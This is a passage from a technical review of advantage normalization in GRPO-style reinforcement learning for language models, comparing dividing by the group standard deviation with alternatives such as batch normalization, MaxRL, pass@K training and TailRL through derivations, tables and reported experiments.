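| Group standard deviation | 62.35 | 58.20 | 60.28 |
| Batch standard deviation | 63.60 | 58.00 | 60.80 |

Removing normalization lowered performance by about 13 points, with nearly all of the drop on AppWorld. But dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked as well as dividing by the group's, so the gain came from controlling the size of the updates, and the extra weight on easy and hard prompts had no visible benefit. It is less clear why the size mattered so much, since Adam normally evens out much of it. A fixed learning rate chosen for normalized advantages may have been wrong for the raw ones.

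*GAGPO* (2026) contradicts the second half of that reading. It trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shop. Removing normalization hurt performance more than removing any other component, and replacing group normalization with batch normalization also hurt it. However, GAGPO gives each step of a task its own advantage, so its groups differ in more than the share of successes, and the result may not carry over to whole answers marked right or wrong. *Learning to Correct* (2026), which trains models to use a second attempt when the first fails, also supports the division. On a maze task with groups of 16, dividing by the group's standard deviation made all three methods it compared more sample-efficient.

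Removing the division failed most severely in *GDPO* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call tools with separate rewards for correctness and format. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 30.18% with GRPO and 29.26% without the division. The share of answers in the correct format was 76.33% with the division and 0% without it, down from 4.74% before training. The run without the division earned more correctness reward during training than GRPO did, but it failed to learn the format. Balancing two rewards is a different problem from balancing prompts, but someone who removes the division from a working recipe may run into both.

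In other experiments, the division has also given worse results, but by a smaller margin. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA, with rewards that depend on the whole group. With two samples per group, the division made no clear difference. With four, the error was 0.207 with the division and 0.181 without it. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared training with and without the division on simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum. The scores were within 0.003 of each other in every setting except a version of the pendulum task with 25-step episodes, where training with the division scored lower.

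The paper explains that exception by extending the difficulty-bias argument to graded rewards. With the division, a starting position where all attempts score about the same counts as much as one where there is far more to learn. The paper also notes that the reweighting is limited to a factor of about two when rewards are right-or-wrong and groups have at most 16 samples. That limit may be why mathematics experiments tend to find no difference. In the control tasks where the rules tied, the spread of most groups also stayed within a factor of about three, so training can apparently tolerate a bias of that size.

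### What trainers use

DeepSeek divided by the group's standard deviation when it trained R1-Zero, and DAPO kept the division while changing much else. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, instead describes subtracting the group mean and then normalizing over each minibatch, the portion of a batch used for one optimizer step. Mistral also compared group, minibatch and no normalization, and found no significant difference. Khatri and colleagues used a batch-wide divisor in their recipe, as did SeeUPO.

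The design of Mistral's reward supports its choice better than its experiment does. An answer earns 0.1 for following the required format and another 0.9 for being correct. It can also earn 0.1 for staying in the user's language and lose up to 0.1 for running close to the length limit. Suppose eight answers are all correct and one of them loses the full 0.1 for length. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would give that answer an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong answer in the group. Dividing instead by a minibatch standard deviation of, say, 0.4 would give it about −0.22.

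*CUA-Gym* (2026) does not divide by the standard deviation. It trains agents to operate a computer, with 16 attempts per prompt and a reward between 0 and 1 for partial progress, on models as large as the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. The report says that the developers turned the division off deliberately, because their reward already has a fixed scale and they expect the division to amplify noise when all the attempts go almost equally well. *SAPD* (2026), a method for learning from recorded agent experience, omits the division for a similar reason. Even with the usual small constant in the denominator, such as 0.0001, the division can enlarge a very small difference by a factor approaching 10,000. The paper adds that this doesn't prove normalization is harmful in general.

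The reasons in these reports mostly concern graded rewards and stable updates, so they may not give a developer with a 0/1 checker and groups of 16 a strong practical reason to remove the division.

### Biased relative to what

The word "bias" makes the original argument sound more conclusive than it is. An estimator is biased if its average differs from the quantity it is meant to estimate, and Liu and colleagues chose the gradient of the average pass rate as that quantity. Bay and Yearick describe the same fact more neutrally, saying that dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. Someone who wanted to train on that changed objective could equally well call Dr. GRPO biased.

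There is also no special reason to treat the average pass rate on the training questions as the right target. Trainers choose those questions, often by difficulty. Mistral started its difficulty filter with 501,000 mathematics problems and kept 38,000, removing the easiest ones and those its models never solved. Khatri and colleagues stopped training on prompts that had become too easy, and the performance ceiling rose. Both steps give some prompts a weight of zero, a far more drastic change than a factor of 1.5 or 2, yet nobody calls them a bias. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, the pass rate on the training questions was plainly a means to better accuracy on harder tests. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with its native prompt format, and GSM8K gave the best final performance even though its questions are much simpler than those in the tests. Accuracy on the tests nearly doubled.

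The objection still has some force after this reply. A trainer who filters the data decides the weights, and anyone can read what that decision was. The division's weights depend on which answers happen to be sampled. Suppose the model answers the same prompt eight times on two occasions, succeeding once on the first and four times on the second. The prompt gets 1.51 times as much weight on the first occasion, though nothing about it has changed. *DeepSeekMath* gives no argument for weighting prompts this way. A trainer who thinks hard prompts deserve more attention can increase their weight directly, without giving the same boost to prompts that the model already solves nine times out of ten.

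## The case for keeping the division

Papers published since *DeepSeekMath* give two arguments for dividing by the standard deviation. The first is that the division makes training maximize a different objective from the average pass rate, and that this objective is just as legitimate. The second keeps the average pass rate as the objective and holds that the division gives each prompt a suitable step size. The arguments are hard to combine because they differ on whether the division changes the objective.

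### What one sample has at stake

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, found the objective by looking at one sample while holding its siblings' results fixed. Suppose that $s$ of the $G-1$ siblings succeed. If the sample also succeeds, the group has $s+1$ successes and the sample receives an advantage $b_s$. If it fails, the group has $s$ successes and the sample receives $a_s$. With the division, and ignoring the small constant in the denominator, these are

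$$b_s = \sqrt{\frac{G-s-1}{s+1}}, \qquad a_s = -\sqrt{\frac{s}{G-s}}$$

The difference $b_s - a_s$ is the sample's *stake*, or how much higher its advantage is if it succeeds than if it fails. The table lists the stakes in a group of eight.

| Successful siblings out of 7 | Advantage if it succeeds | Advantage if it fails | Stake, divided | Stake, mean-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 0 | 2.65 | 0.875 |
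| 1 | 1.73 | −0.38 | 2.11 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 1.29 | −0.58 | 1.87 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1.00 | −0.77 | 1.77 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.77 | −1.00 | 1.77 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.58 | −1.29 | 1.87 | 0.875 |
| 6 | 0.38 | −1.73 | 2.11 | 0.875 |
| 7 | 0 | −2.65 | 2.65 | 0.875 |

If the other seven samples in the group all fail, a sample gets an advantage of 2.65 for succeeding and zero for failing, because advantages are all zero when every sample fails. If the other seven all succeed, it gets zero for succeeding and -2.65 for failing. The gap between the advantages for success and failure is the same in both cases, and it is smallest when the other samples are about evenly split.

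The stake varies with the siblings' results only because of the division. Without the division, the stake is always $1 - 1/G$. A rare success still receives a larger mean-only advantage than a common one. But a failure on a hard prompt receives a smaller penalty than a failure on an easy one, by the same amount, so the two effects cancel in the difference between success and failure.

### From the stake to an objective

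On a given prompt, a sample with exactly $s$ successful siblings contributes an average update equal to the stake, $b_s - a_s$, times the gradient of the pass rate $p$. The model draws the sample's answer independently of its siblings' answers, so we can average over every answer it might give. Correct answers have total probability $p$ and receive advantage $b_s$, so they contribute $b_s \nabla p$. Wrong answers have total probability $1-p$ and receive advantage $a_s$, so they contribute $a_s \nabla(1-p) = -a_s \nabla p$. The two contributions add up to $(b_s - a_s)\nabla p$.

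The number of successful siblings follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over it gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big] = w_G(p)\,\nabla_\theta\, p, \qquad w_G(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{G-1} \binom{G-1}{s} p^s (1-p)^{G-1-s}\,(b_s - a_s)$$

The weight $w_G(p)$ is the average stake at pass rate $p$, and it measures how much a small gain in pass rate counts at that point. The implicit objective is the function of $p$ whose slope is $w_G(p)$. Under the mean-only rule, the weight is the same at every pass rate, so the objective is proportional to the pass rate.

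With the division, the limit for large groups is simple. The fraction of successful siblings approaches $p$, so $b_s$ approaches $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and $a_s$ approaches $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Their difference is

$$w(p) = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} + \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{d}{dp}\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

In large groups, GRPO performs gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the training prompts, where $p$ is a prompt's pass rate. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, arrive at the same function and describe GRPO as a mean-only method applied to a transformed reward. Other weightings give other transforms, such as $\log p$.

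The weight is about 4.6 at pass rates of 0.05 and 0.95, and 2 at 0.5. Liu and colleagues call this weighting a difficulty bias, and Davis and Recht obtain it as the slope of an objective.

With groups of eight, the scaling matches the arcsine only loosely. The average stake is 2.47 at a pass rate of 0.05 and 1.86 at 0.5, a ratio of 1.3, compared with 2.3 for the arcsine's slope. The average stake never exceeds 2.65, the stake of a sample whose siblings all fail or all succeed, whereas the arcsine's slope grows without limit as the pass rate approaches 0 or 1. The small constant added to the standard deviation can weaken the effect further. Davis and Recht show that as this constant grows, the implicit objective approaches the pass rate itself, because a constant much larger than the standard deviation acts as a fixed divisor.

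### Why an arcsine

Statisticians knew this transform long before anyone trained a language model. A pass rate estimated from $G$ samples has a variance of $p(1-p)/G$, which depends on the pass rate itself. With 100 samples, the standard error is 5 percentage points at a pass rate of 0.5 but 2.2 points at 0.05. Applying $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ to the estimate multiplies its standard error by the slope of the transform, approximately:

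$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{G}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{G}}$$

The arcsine is a *variance-stabilizing transform* because the pass rate cancels out of the transformed estimate's standard error. With 100 samples, that error is about 0.1 on hard, middling and easy prompts alike, although the approximation fails when the pass rate is very close to 0 or 1.

The objective therefore measures progress in units of sampling error. Raising a pass rate from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.10 to the objective, and raising one from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.19. Going from 0 to 0.05 adds 0.45, and so does going from 0.95 to 1. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) describes the same property geometrically. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $(\sqrt{p}, \sqrt{1-p})$ traces a quarter circle, and $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is the distance travelled along it. In large groups, GRPO gives equal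 weight to equal distances along this arc.

The variance-stabilization description is elegant, but it doesn't show that the weights are right. Equal sampling error makes two estimates equally easy to tell apart from their neighbours, without making the corresponding gains equally valuable to someone who wants a better model. The transform might still help if it made training steadier, but Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave open whether variance stabilization is linked to stable optimization.

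Treating the arcsine as the objective affects how other terms should be combined with the reward. Some trainers subtract the penalty for drifting from the reference model from the reward before computing advantages. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that the division then rescales the penalty along with the reward, so the balance between correctness and drift changes from prompt to prompt. They compute the advantage from the checker's reward alone and add the penalty afterwards. A trainer who keeps the division has reason to do the same with any other term that should have a fixed weight.

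### How far the weights shift

How much the arcsine changes training depends on how many prompts have pass rates near 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick calculated the effect for the 215,608 problems in Big-Math, using the share of 64 attempts that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got right on each. In the large-group limit, problems with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 receive 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. The share going to problems with pass rates between 0.4 and 0.6 falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. These shares are calculated from the weights, not measured from a language model's gradients, and they assume that the gradients of right and wrong answers differ by the same amount on every problem.

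The division shifts much less weight to extreme prompts when groups are small. Bay and Yearick also simulated 6,000 prompts for 150 steps with groups of eight. Each prompt had a single parameter that set its pass rate, and the starting pass rates followed the Big-Math distribution. Extreme prompts received 14.3% of the gradient without the division and 17.0% with it. Much of the extra weight disappears because these prompts so often produce groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, which contribute no gradient.

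In the simulation, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached a mean pass rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Bay and Yearick attribute the difference to the extra relative weight that the division gives to prompts with pass rates near 0 or 1.

But dividing by the standard deviation also makes every update larger, by about two to three times in groups of eight. The paper gives no learning rate and describes no adjustment to equalize the overall step sizes. The simulation applies the sampled gradients directly, without an optimizer like Adam to even out their size.

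The average updates in the same one-parameter model give an idea of how much this matters. With groups of eight and equal learning rates, the division raises a prompt's pass rate from 0.01 to 0.5 about 2.8 times faster than the mean-only rule, and from 0.1 to 0.5 about 2.4 times faster. With a learning rate 2.4 times higher, the mean-only rule would match the division's speed on the second prompt and need only about 20% more steps on the first. A higher learning rate would therefore provide most of the division's speedup on hard prompts, and the gap between 0.99 and 0.88 would probably shrink a good deal if the step sizes matched.

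The simulation also can't show whether giving hard prompts extra weight slows or reverses progress on other prompts, because each prompt has its own parameter and updating one doesn't affect the others.

### A step size for each prompt

The other defence rests entirely on step size. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard fact that the gradient gives a function's slope at the current parameters, and that this slope changes as the parameters move. *Curvature* measures how fast the slope changes. A long step is safe where curvature is low but can overshoot where it is high. If the curvature never exceeds $L$, a standard step size is $1/L$.

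Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature of a prompt's pass rate $p$ is at most $4X^2\,p(1-p)$, where $X$ is an upper limit on the size of the model's features. The curvature is therefore small when the model almost always solves or almost always fails a prompt, so the update for that prompt can use a larger step.

By itself, this bound would suggest dividing by the variance, $p(1-p)$, rather than the standard deviation. But a step moves the parameters, and the curvature may be higher at the new point. Over the whole region that one GRPO step can reach, the bound becomes $\tfrac{5}{2}X^2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is proportional to the standard deviation. On this account, dividing by the standard deviation adapts the step size, making steps shorter where the curvature may be high and longer where it cannot be.

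An upper bound on curvature only loosely indicates the curvature. In the one-parameter model, the curvature is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which is zero at a pass rate of 0.5, where the bound is highest. Ge and colleagues therefore test only for a positive association. On a real model, they found a correlation of 0.41 between reward variance and a proxy for curvature when they measured both at the same checkpoint, and no significant correlation when they measured them at different checkpoints.

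They then compare upper bounds on how long the two rules take to approach a point where the gradient vanishes. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the mean-only rule's bound by 2.5 times the average standard deviation over all prompts and steps. A smaller bound is better, so division has the better guarantee when this factor is below 1, which means an average standard deviation below 0.4. In their training runs, the factor ended at 0.28 on easy problems and 0.45 on hard ones.

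The comparison overstates the benefit of the division because it gives the mean-only rule a single step size, small enough for the worst possible curvature. If every prompt had a pass rate of 0.05, all prompts would have the same divisor, and a higher learning rate would have the same effect as the division. Yet the factor would be about 0.54, which clearly favours the division. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that a factor below 1 isn't enough to produce a visible gain. It was already below 1 early in training, when the two rules performed alike.

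The proof also assumes *orthogonality*, meaning that the gradients of different prompts are at right angles, so training on one prompt leaves the pass rates of all the others unchanged. Ge and colleagues called this assumption mild in a 2025 workshop abstract, but they later found that it holds less well as training proceeds. Across 4,950 pairs of grade-school problems, the gradients started nearly at right angles and became increasingly coupled.

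To avoid assuming orthogonality, Ge and colleagues propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that samples each prompt with probability proportional to its standard deviation, then divides by the standard deviation as GRPO does. The two factors cancel, so on average the update points along the gradient of the average pass rate, which is the mean-only rule's objective. The proof for this variant supports normalizing the steps, but not giving extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. Ge and colleagues offer no comparable proof for ordinary GRPO when prompts interfere.

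### A comparison with the learning rate under control

The experiments are the stronger part of the paper. Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, split into easy and hard problems, with groups of eight and three random seeds. Every run subtracted the group mean, and only the divisor varied. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

| Divisor | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
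|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
| Batch standard deviation | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| None | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

They tried five learning rates for each rule and reported results for all three rules at the rate that worked best for the undivided one. Results were qualitatively similar when each rule used its own best rate. This control, which Bay and Yearick's simulation lacks, makes a poorly chosen learning rate an unlikely explanation for the gains. The comparison with the batch divisor is more informative, because that divisor normalizes the updates without changing the balance between prompts. GRPO's divisor beat it by 1.1, 1.8 and 2.6 points. With three seeds and a standard deviation between seeds of 0.4 to 1.3 points, this evidence is encouraging but not strong.

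Part of the benefit was faster learning. After 300 of the 500 iterations, GRPO led the undivided rule by about 3 points on the easy problems and 7 on the hard ones. By the end, the leads had narrowed to 2.1 and 2.9 points, and all the rules were close to the accuracy ceiling on the easy problems.

Results with a 7-billion-parameter model were mixed. After training on the harder levels of MATH, the model scored about 2 points higher on AMC when advantages were divided by the group's standard deviation than when they were divided by the batch's, and about 6 points higher than with no division, but there was only one run of each. Another experiment used all levels of MATH for training, and the model could already solve 68% of the problems before it began. Across three seeds, accuracy on those problems late in training was 85.9% with the group's standard deviation, 85.4% with the batch's and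 86.1% with no division. These differences were within the variation between seeds. IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, apparently because it stopped drawing solved problems.

Ge and colleagues explain the tie by suggesting that the prompts that still produced mixed groups were too similar. If those prompts have similar pass rates, they also have similar divisors, so the division barely changes their relative weight. That is plausible. But even when pass rates differ widely, the division can change the balance between two mixed groups of eight by a factor of only about 1.5, so it is a little surprising that it raised GSM8K scores by several points.

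An earlier abstract of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* also reports better stability and convergence on synthetic tasks, with the greatest benefit on harder problems with high reward variance. It gives no figures, and the 2026 version contains no synthetic tasks, so the abstract adds little evidence. Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference between dividing by the group's standard deviation and dividing by the batch's in much larger runs with 16 samples per prompt. The GSM8K results support little more than an expectation that the division will speed up learning in some small runs with varied prompts.

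### When prompts compete

Davis and Recht derive the arcsine objective but see no reason to prefer it, or any other transform, to the pass rate itself. With a single training question, maximizing any increasing transform of the pass rate is equivalent to maximizing the pass rate. With many questions, the transforms still share an optimum if the model is expressive enough to solve every question and training finds the best solution, because a pass rate of 1 on every question maximizes them all. Davis and Recht compare the choice of transform to the choice between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which yield comparable classifiers given enough data. They expect the best choice to vary with the task.

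Training runs seldom meet those conditions, partly because time is limited. In the one-parameter model with large groups, the mean-only rule takes about 8 times as long to raise a prompt's success rate from 0.01 to 0.5 as from 0.1 to 0.5. With the division, the ratio is 3.7. Neither ratio depends on the learning rate, so two runs with the same optimum can leave different prompts unsolved if they are stopped early. In groups of eight the difference is again much smaller, because the division lowers the ratio only to about 7.

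Limited capacity matters however long training runs. Suppose two prompts draw on the same parameters, and the model can either reach a pass rate of 0.7 on both or reach 0.98 on one and 0.40 on the other. The average pass rate is higher for the even outcome (0.70 versus 0.69), but the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is higher for the uneven one (2.11 versus 1.98).

At lower pass rates, the ranking reverses. Compared with passing both prompts at 0.30, passing one at 0.60 and the other at 0.02 gives a slightly higher average pass rate but a lower arcsine total, 1.03 against 1.16. The arcsine's slope falls until the pass rate reaches 0.5 and then rises, so the total is higher when success is spread among prompts the model mostly fails and concentrated among prompts it mostly solves. A trainer might well want the first effect, but it's harder to think of one who would deliberately choose the second.

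Competition between prompts also undermines the curvature argument. Under orthogonality, a longer step on one prompt doesn't affect the others, so the division can change how fast each prompt improves without changing where training ends up. Once prompts interfere, a longer step on one can undo progress on another, so the step size acts as a weight. Curvature indicates how far a step can safely go, but it gives no basis for favoring one prompt's progress over another's. A trainer who keeps the division then has to justify the weights themselves, and the hardest to justify is the extra weight on prompts that the model already solves almost every time.

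## The case for weighting hard prompts more heavily

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 also question the weight on easy prompts. They propose giving hard prompts more weight than GRPO does and nearly solved prompts less, rather than weighting all prompts equally.

In large groups, the divisor determines how much weight hard prompts get. The table lists the weight on a prompt's gradient for four divisors, with the objective each one implies.

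| Divisor | Implicit objective | Weight | $p=0.05$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $p$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Mean | $\log p$ | $1/p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | $1/(p(1-p))$ | 21 | 4 | 21 |

Changing the learning rate scales every prompt's weight by the same factor, so only the ratios between weights matter. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 gets 2.3 times as much weight as a prompt at 0.5 when the trainer divides by the standard deviation, 5.3 times as much when it divides by the variance, and 10 times as much when it divides by the mean. A prompt at 0.95 also gets 2.3 times as much weight as one at 0.5 with the standard deviation and 5.3 times as much with the variance, but only about half as much with the mean.

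Davis and Recht mention dividing by the variance as an option and note that this makes the objective roughly the log-odds of success. With rewards of 0 and 1, it also gives every mixed group the same total. Dai and colleagues used that standard when they judged GRPO too weak on hard prompts. But dividing by the variance also more than doubles the relative weight that GRPO gives to a prompt with a success rate of 0.95. Of the four rules, only division by the mean favours hard prompts without also favouring easy ones.

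### Maximizing the logarithm of the pass rate

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose dividing by the mean. They start from ordinary classifier training, which maximizes the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. A model that reasons before it answers also has a probability of being right, which is its pass rate. They argue that trainers would maximize the logarithm of the pass rate too if they could differentiate through the sampling of an answer, and that maximizing expected reward is a workaround.

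The logarithmic objective counts equal proportional gains equally, so raising a pass rate from 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much as raising one from 0.4 to 0.8. The second gain adds 40 times as much as the first under the mean-only rule's objective, and about 10 times as much under GRPO's arcsine objective.

Expanding the logarithm shows how it relates to ordinary reinforcement learning:

$$\log p = -\sum_{K=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^K}{K}$$

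Here $(1-p)^K$ is the probability that $K$ samples all fail. The first term, $-(1-p)$, has the same gradient as the pass rate, so a trainer who maximizes expected reward is keeping the first term and ignoring the rest. The later terms matter most on hard prompts, where a long run of failures is likely. Keeping the first $T$ terms gives a weight of

$$w_T(p) = \frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}$$

This equals 1 when $T=1$ and approaches $1/p$ as $T$ grows.

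To estimate the gradient, Tajwar and colleagues average the scores $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ over the successful samples only, dividing by the number of successes $k$ where the standard estimator divides by $G$. Whenever a group has at least one success, this average is an unbiased estimate of $\nabla_\theta \log p$. The probability of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^G$, so the average over all groups is $w_G(p)\nabla_\theta p$, exactly the gradient of the first $G$ terms. Subtracting the mean score of the whole group then reduces the noise, and the advantage becomes

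$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The method, MaxRL, makes no update when every sample fails, which lowers the number of terms to $G-1$. It is a one-line change in existing GRPO code.

In a group of eight, a lone success receives an advantage of 7 and each failure receives −1. If the group is evenly split, the advantages are 1 and −1. With seven successes, each success receives 0.14 and the lone failure receives −1, whereas GRPO would give that failure −2.65. The average weight in groups of eight is 6.0 at a pass rate of 0.05, 2.0 at 0.5 and 1.05 at 0.95. A hard prompt therefore counts about three times as much as one of medium difficulty, compared with ten times in the table and 1.3 times under GRPO.

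Under the mean-only rule, a larger group gives a less noisy estimate of the same gradient. Under MaxRL, it also brings the objective closer to $\log p$, because $T$ grows with group size.

The maximum-likelihood argument applies only to some kinds of question. Davis and Recht, who derived almost the same objective from a method that trains only on correct answers, point out that it has no natural reading as maximum likelihood unless the question has a single correct answer. A mathematics problem with one final answer meets this condition if we treat the reasoning as a hidden intermediate step, but a maze with several valid routes or a program that could be written in many ways does not. They see no more reason to prefer the logarithm than the arcsine, so the case for the logarithm has to rest on results.

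### What the experiments found

The first test used image classification, where the trainer can also maximize the logarithm exactly and compare the results with MaxRL's. Tajwar and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet photographs, with a reward of 1 for sampling the right label. Ordinary policy-gradient training made little progress from the low initial pass rates, even with very many samples per image. MaxRL came closer to exact maximum likelihood as the number of samples rose, and tracked it closely when there were enough samples.

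They then trained a small transformer of about 3 million parameters to solve mazes, using a million different mazes and 4 to 128 samples per maze. They compared MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a mean-only method that leaves each sample out of its own baseline. MaxRL with 4 samples did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128.

On GSM8K, the best method depended on how long training lasted. A 360-million-parameter model trained with GRPO or RLOO reached its best single-answer accuracy after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL improved more slowly but overtook both at around 30 passes and was still improving at 50.

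The largest runs trained Qwen3 base models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 1,000 steps on the Polaris mathematics problems, with 16 samples per prompt. When each model gave one answer per problem, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's accuracy on four benchmarks. The difference was larger in *pass@K*, the probability that at least one of $K$ answers is correct. MaxRL improved on both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of eight comparisons, and GRPO needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times as many samples to match it. This reduction in samples assumes a perfect checker to pick out the correct answer, and it would matter little to someone who asks a question only once.

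Khatri and colleagues trained on the same collection of problems and found that the choice of divisor hardly mattered. However, they did not try dividing by the mean, and they judged runs by the average pass rate, where MaxRL's advantage is smaller.

These results support giving hard prompts more weight, but they don't show that GRPO's extra weight on easy prompts does damage. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that it may contribute to a known side effect of reinforcement learning, in which the model's single answers improve while its pass@K falls. But on GSM8K, pass@K fell sharply under both GRPO and RLOO, even though RLOO gives easy prompts no extra weight. Too little weight on hard prompts would explain both declines. Tajwar and colleagues also report that GRPO and RLOO pushed pass rates on individual prompts towards 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them spread out and found at least one correct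 answer to more training prompts.

### The price of a large weight

A weight of $1/p$ is largest when a group has the fewest successes, and so the least evidence about what works. In a group of eight with one success, the squared advantages under MaxRL add up to 56, compared with 8 in an even split. Under GRPO they add up to 8 in both cases. If the responses' gradients are unrelated and equal in length, the group with one success would move the parameters about 2.6 times as far under MaxRL as under GRPO, and much of that movement would be noise. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is noisy when successes are few, and they find that it becomes more stable with larger groups.

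The lone success may also be a mistake by the checker. If the model truly solves a prompt 1% of the time and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, about half the passes on that prompt are mistaken. MaxRL multiplies a lone mistaken pass by 7, where GRPO would multiply it by 2.65.

No choice of weight helps when every sample in a group fails. On very hard prompts this happens to most groups, so they contribute no gradient under any of the four rules. The finite group size also limits MaxRL's average weight to $G-1$, however hard the prompt. Davis and Recht note that these algorithms cannot make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers.

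### Training for one success in several tries

Another way to favour hard prompts is to train directly on pass@K. This suits tasks such as programming, where a user can run several candidate solutions and keep one that works. The objective is $1-(1-p)^K$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}K = K(1-p)^{K-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

As Thrampoulidis and colleagues explain, $(1-p)^{K-1}$ is the probability that the other $K-1$ tries all fail. One more success matters only in that case, so the weight on a prompt falls as the model gets better at it, and falls more steeply when $K$ is larger.

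| $K$ | Weight at $p=0.05$ | Weight at $p=0.5$ | Weight at $p=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 0.06 | almost 0 |

With $K=8$, a prompt with a success rate of 0.05 counts about 90 times as much as one at 0.5, because eight tries at the easier prompt already produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. Which prompts count as hard also depends on $K$. At $K=64$, the weight at 0.05 falls back to about 2.5, because 64 tries would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time, and the emphasis shifts to even harder prompts.

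Optimizing only pass@K removes most of the signal for making a fairly reliable answer more reliable. In the unbiased estimator that Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive, a correct answer gets no reinforcement if its group contains fewer than $K-1$ failures. MaxRL avoids this by using the gradient of $\log p$, which is the sum of the pass@K gradients for every $K$, each divided by its $K$. The $K=1$ term keeps the weight from falling below 1. Because the objective includes pass@K for every $K$, MaxRL's strong pass@K results are partly by design.

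Thrampoulidis and colleagues also discuss a smaller fix to GRPO. Chen and colleagues had mixed the advantages from their pass@K version of GRPO with the ordinary ones so that easier prompts would keep some signal. In most settings, this is close to multiplying each GRPO advantage by the group's failure rate, a rule that Thrampoulidis and colleagues call Skew-R. In large groups, Skew-R's weight is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, or 4.4 at a pass rate of 0.05, 1 at 0.5 and 0.23 at 0.95. Hard prompts get almost the same weight as in GRPO, but easy prompts no longer get extra weight. Similarly, the Kimi k1.5 team sampled prompts in proportion to their failure rates.

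Skew-R addresses the complaint about nearly solved prompts more directly than MaxRL does, because it barely changes the absolute weight on the hardest ones. Thrampoulidis and colleagues interpret it as adding a regularizer, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, that is largest when right and wrong answers are equally likely and may discourage overfitting to the training prompts. They offer this as an intuition and describe their experiments with such rules as a proof of concept. They also warn that in small groups the observed failure rate is a noisy estimate of the true rate. A prompt with a true success rate of 0.5 will sometimes produce seven successes in eight attempts and lose most of its weight for that step.

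### Rare successes when rewards are graded

MaxRL is defined for rewards of 0 and 1. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends it to graded rewards by treating every possible score as a pass mark. Its method, TailRL, maximizes the log-probability of beating a pass mark, averaged over all pass marks between 0 and 1. In each group, every pass mark carries equal credit, split evenly among the samples that beat it, so a sample that alone beats a high mark gets all the credit for that mark.

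Unlike GRPO's division by the standard deviation, this weighting preserves the size of reward differences. If one of eight samples scores $\delta$ above seven equal ones, its advantage on MaxRL's scale is $7\delta$. A lead of 0.01 therefore gives an advantage of 0.07, and a full success among seven failures gives an advantage of 7.

In the most relevant experiment, Ramasubramanian and colleagues varied how often the model succeeded before reinforcement learning began. They gave models partial credit for getting near the exit of a maze and full credit for a shortest path, which the starting models found between about 1% and 0.01% of the time. At about 1%, TailRL, GRPO and RLOO performed similarly. As the initial rate fell, GRPO and RLOO stopped learning reliably, while TailRL continued to improve. A method that trained directly for the best of several tries also improved throughout, but did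 worse than TailRL on single attempts. At 0.01%, fewer than 1 in 600 groups of 16 contain a shortest path. With a pass/fail checker, nearly every group would have provided no training signal, so partial credit must have supplied most of the early signal.

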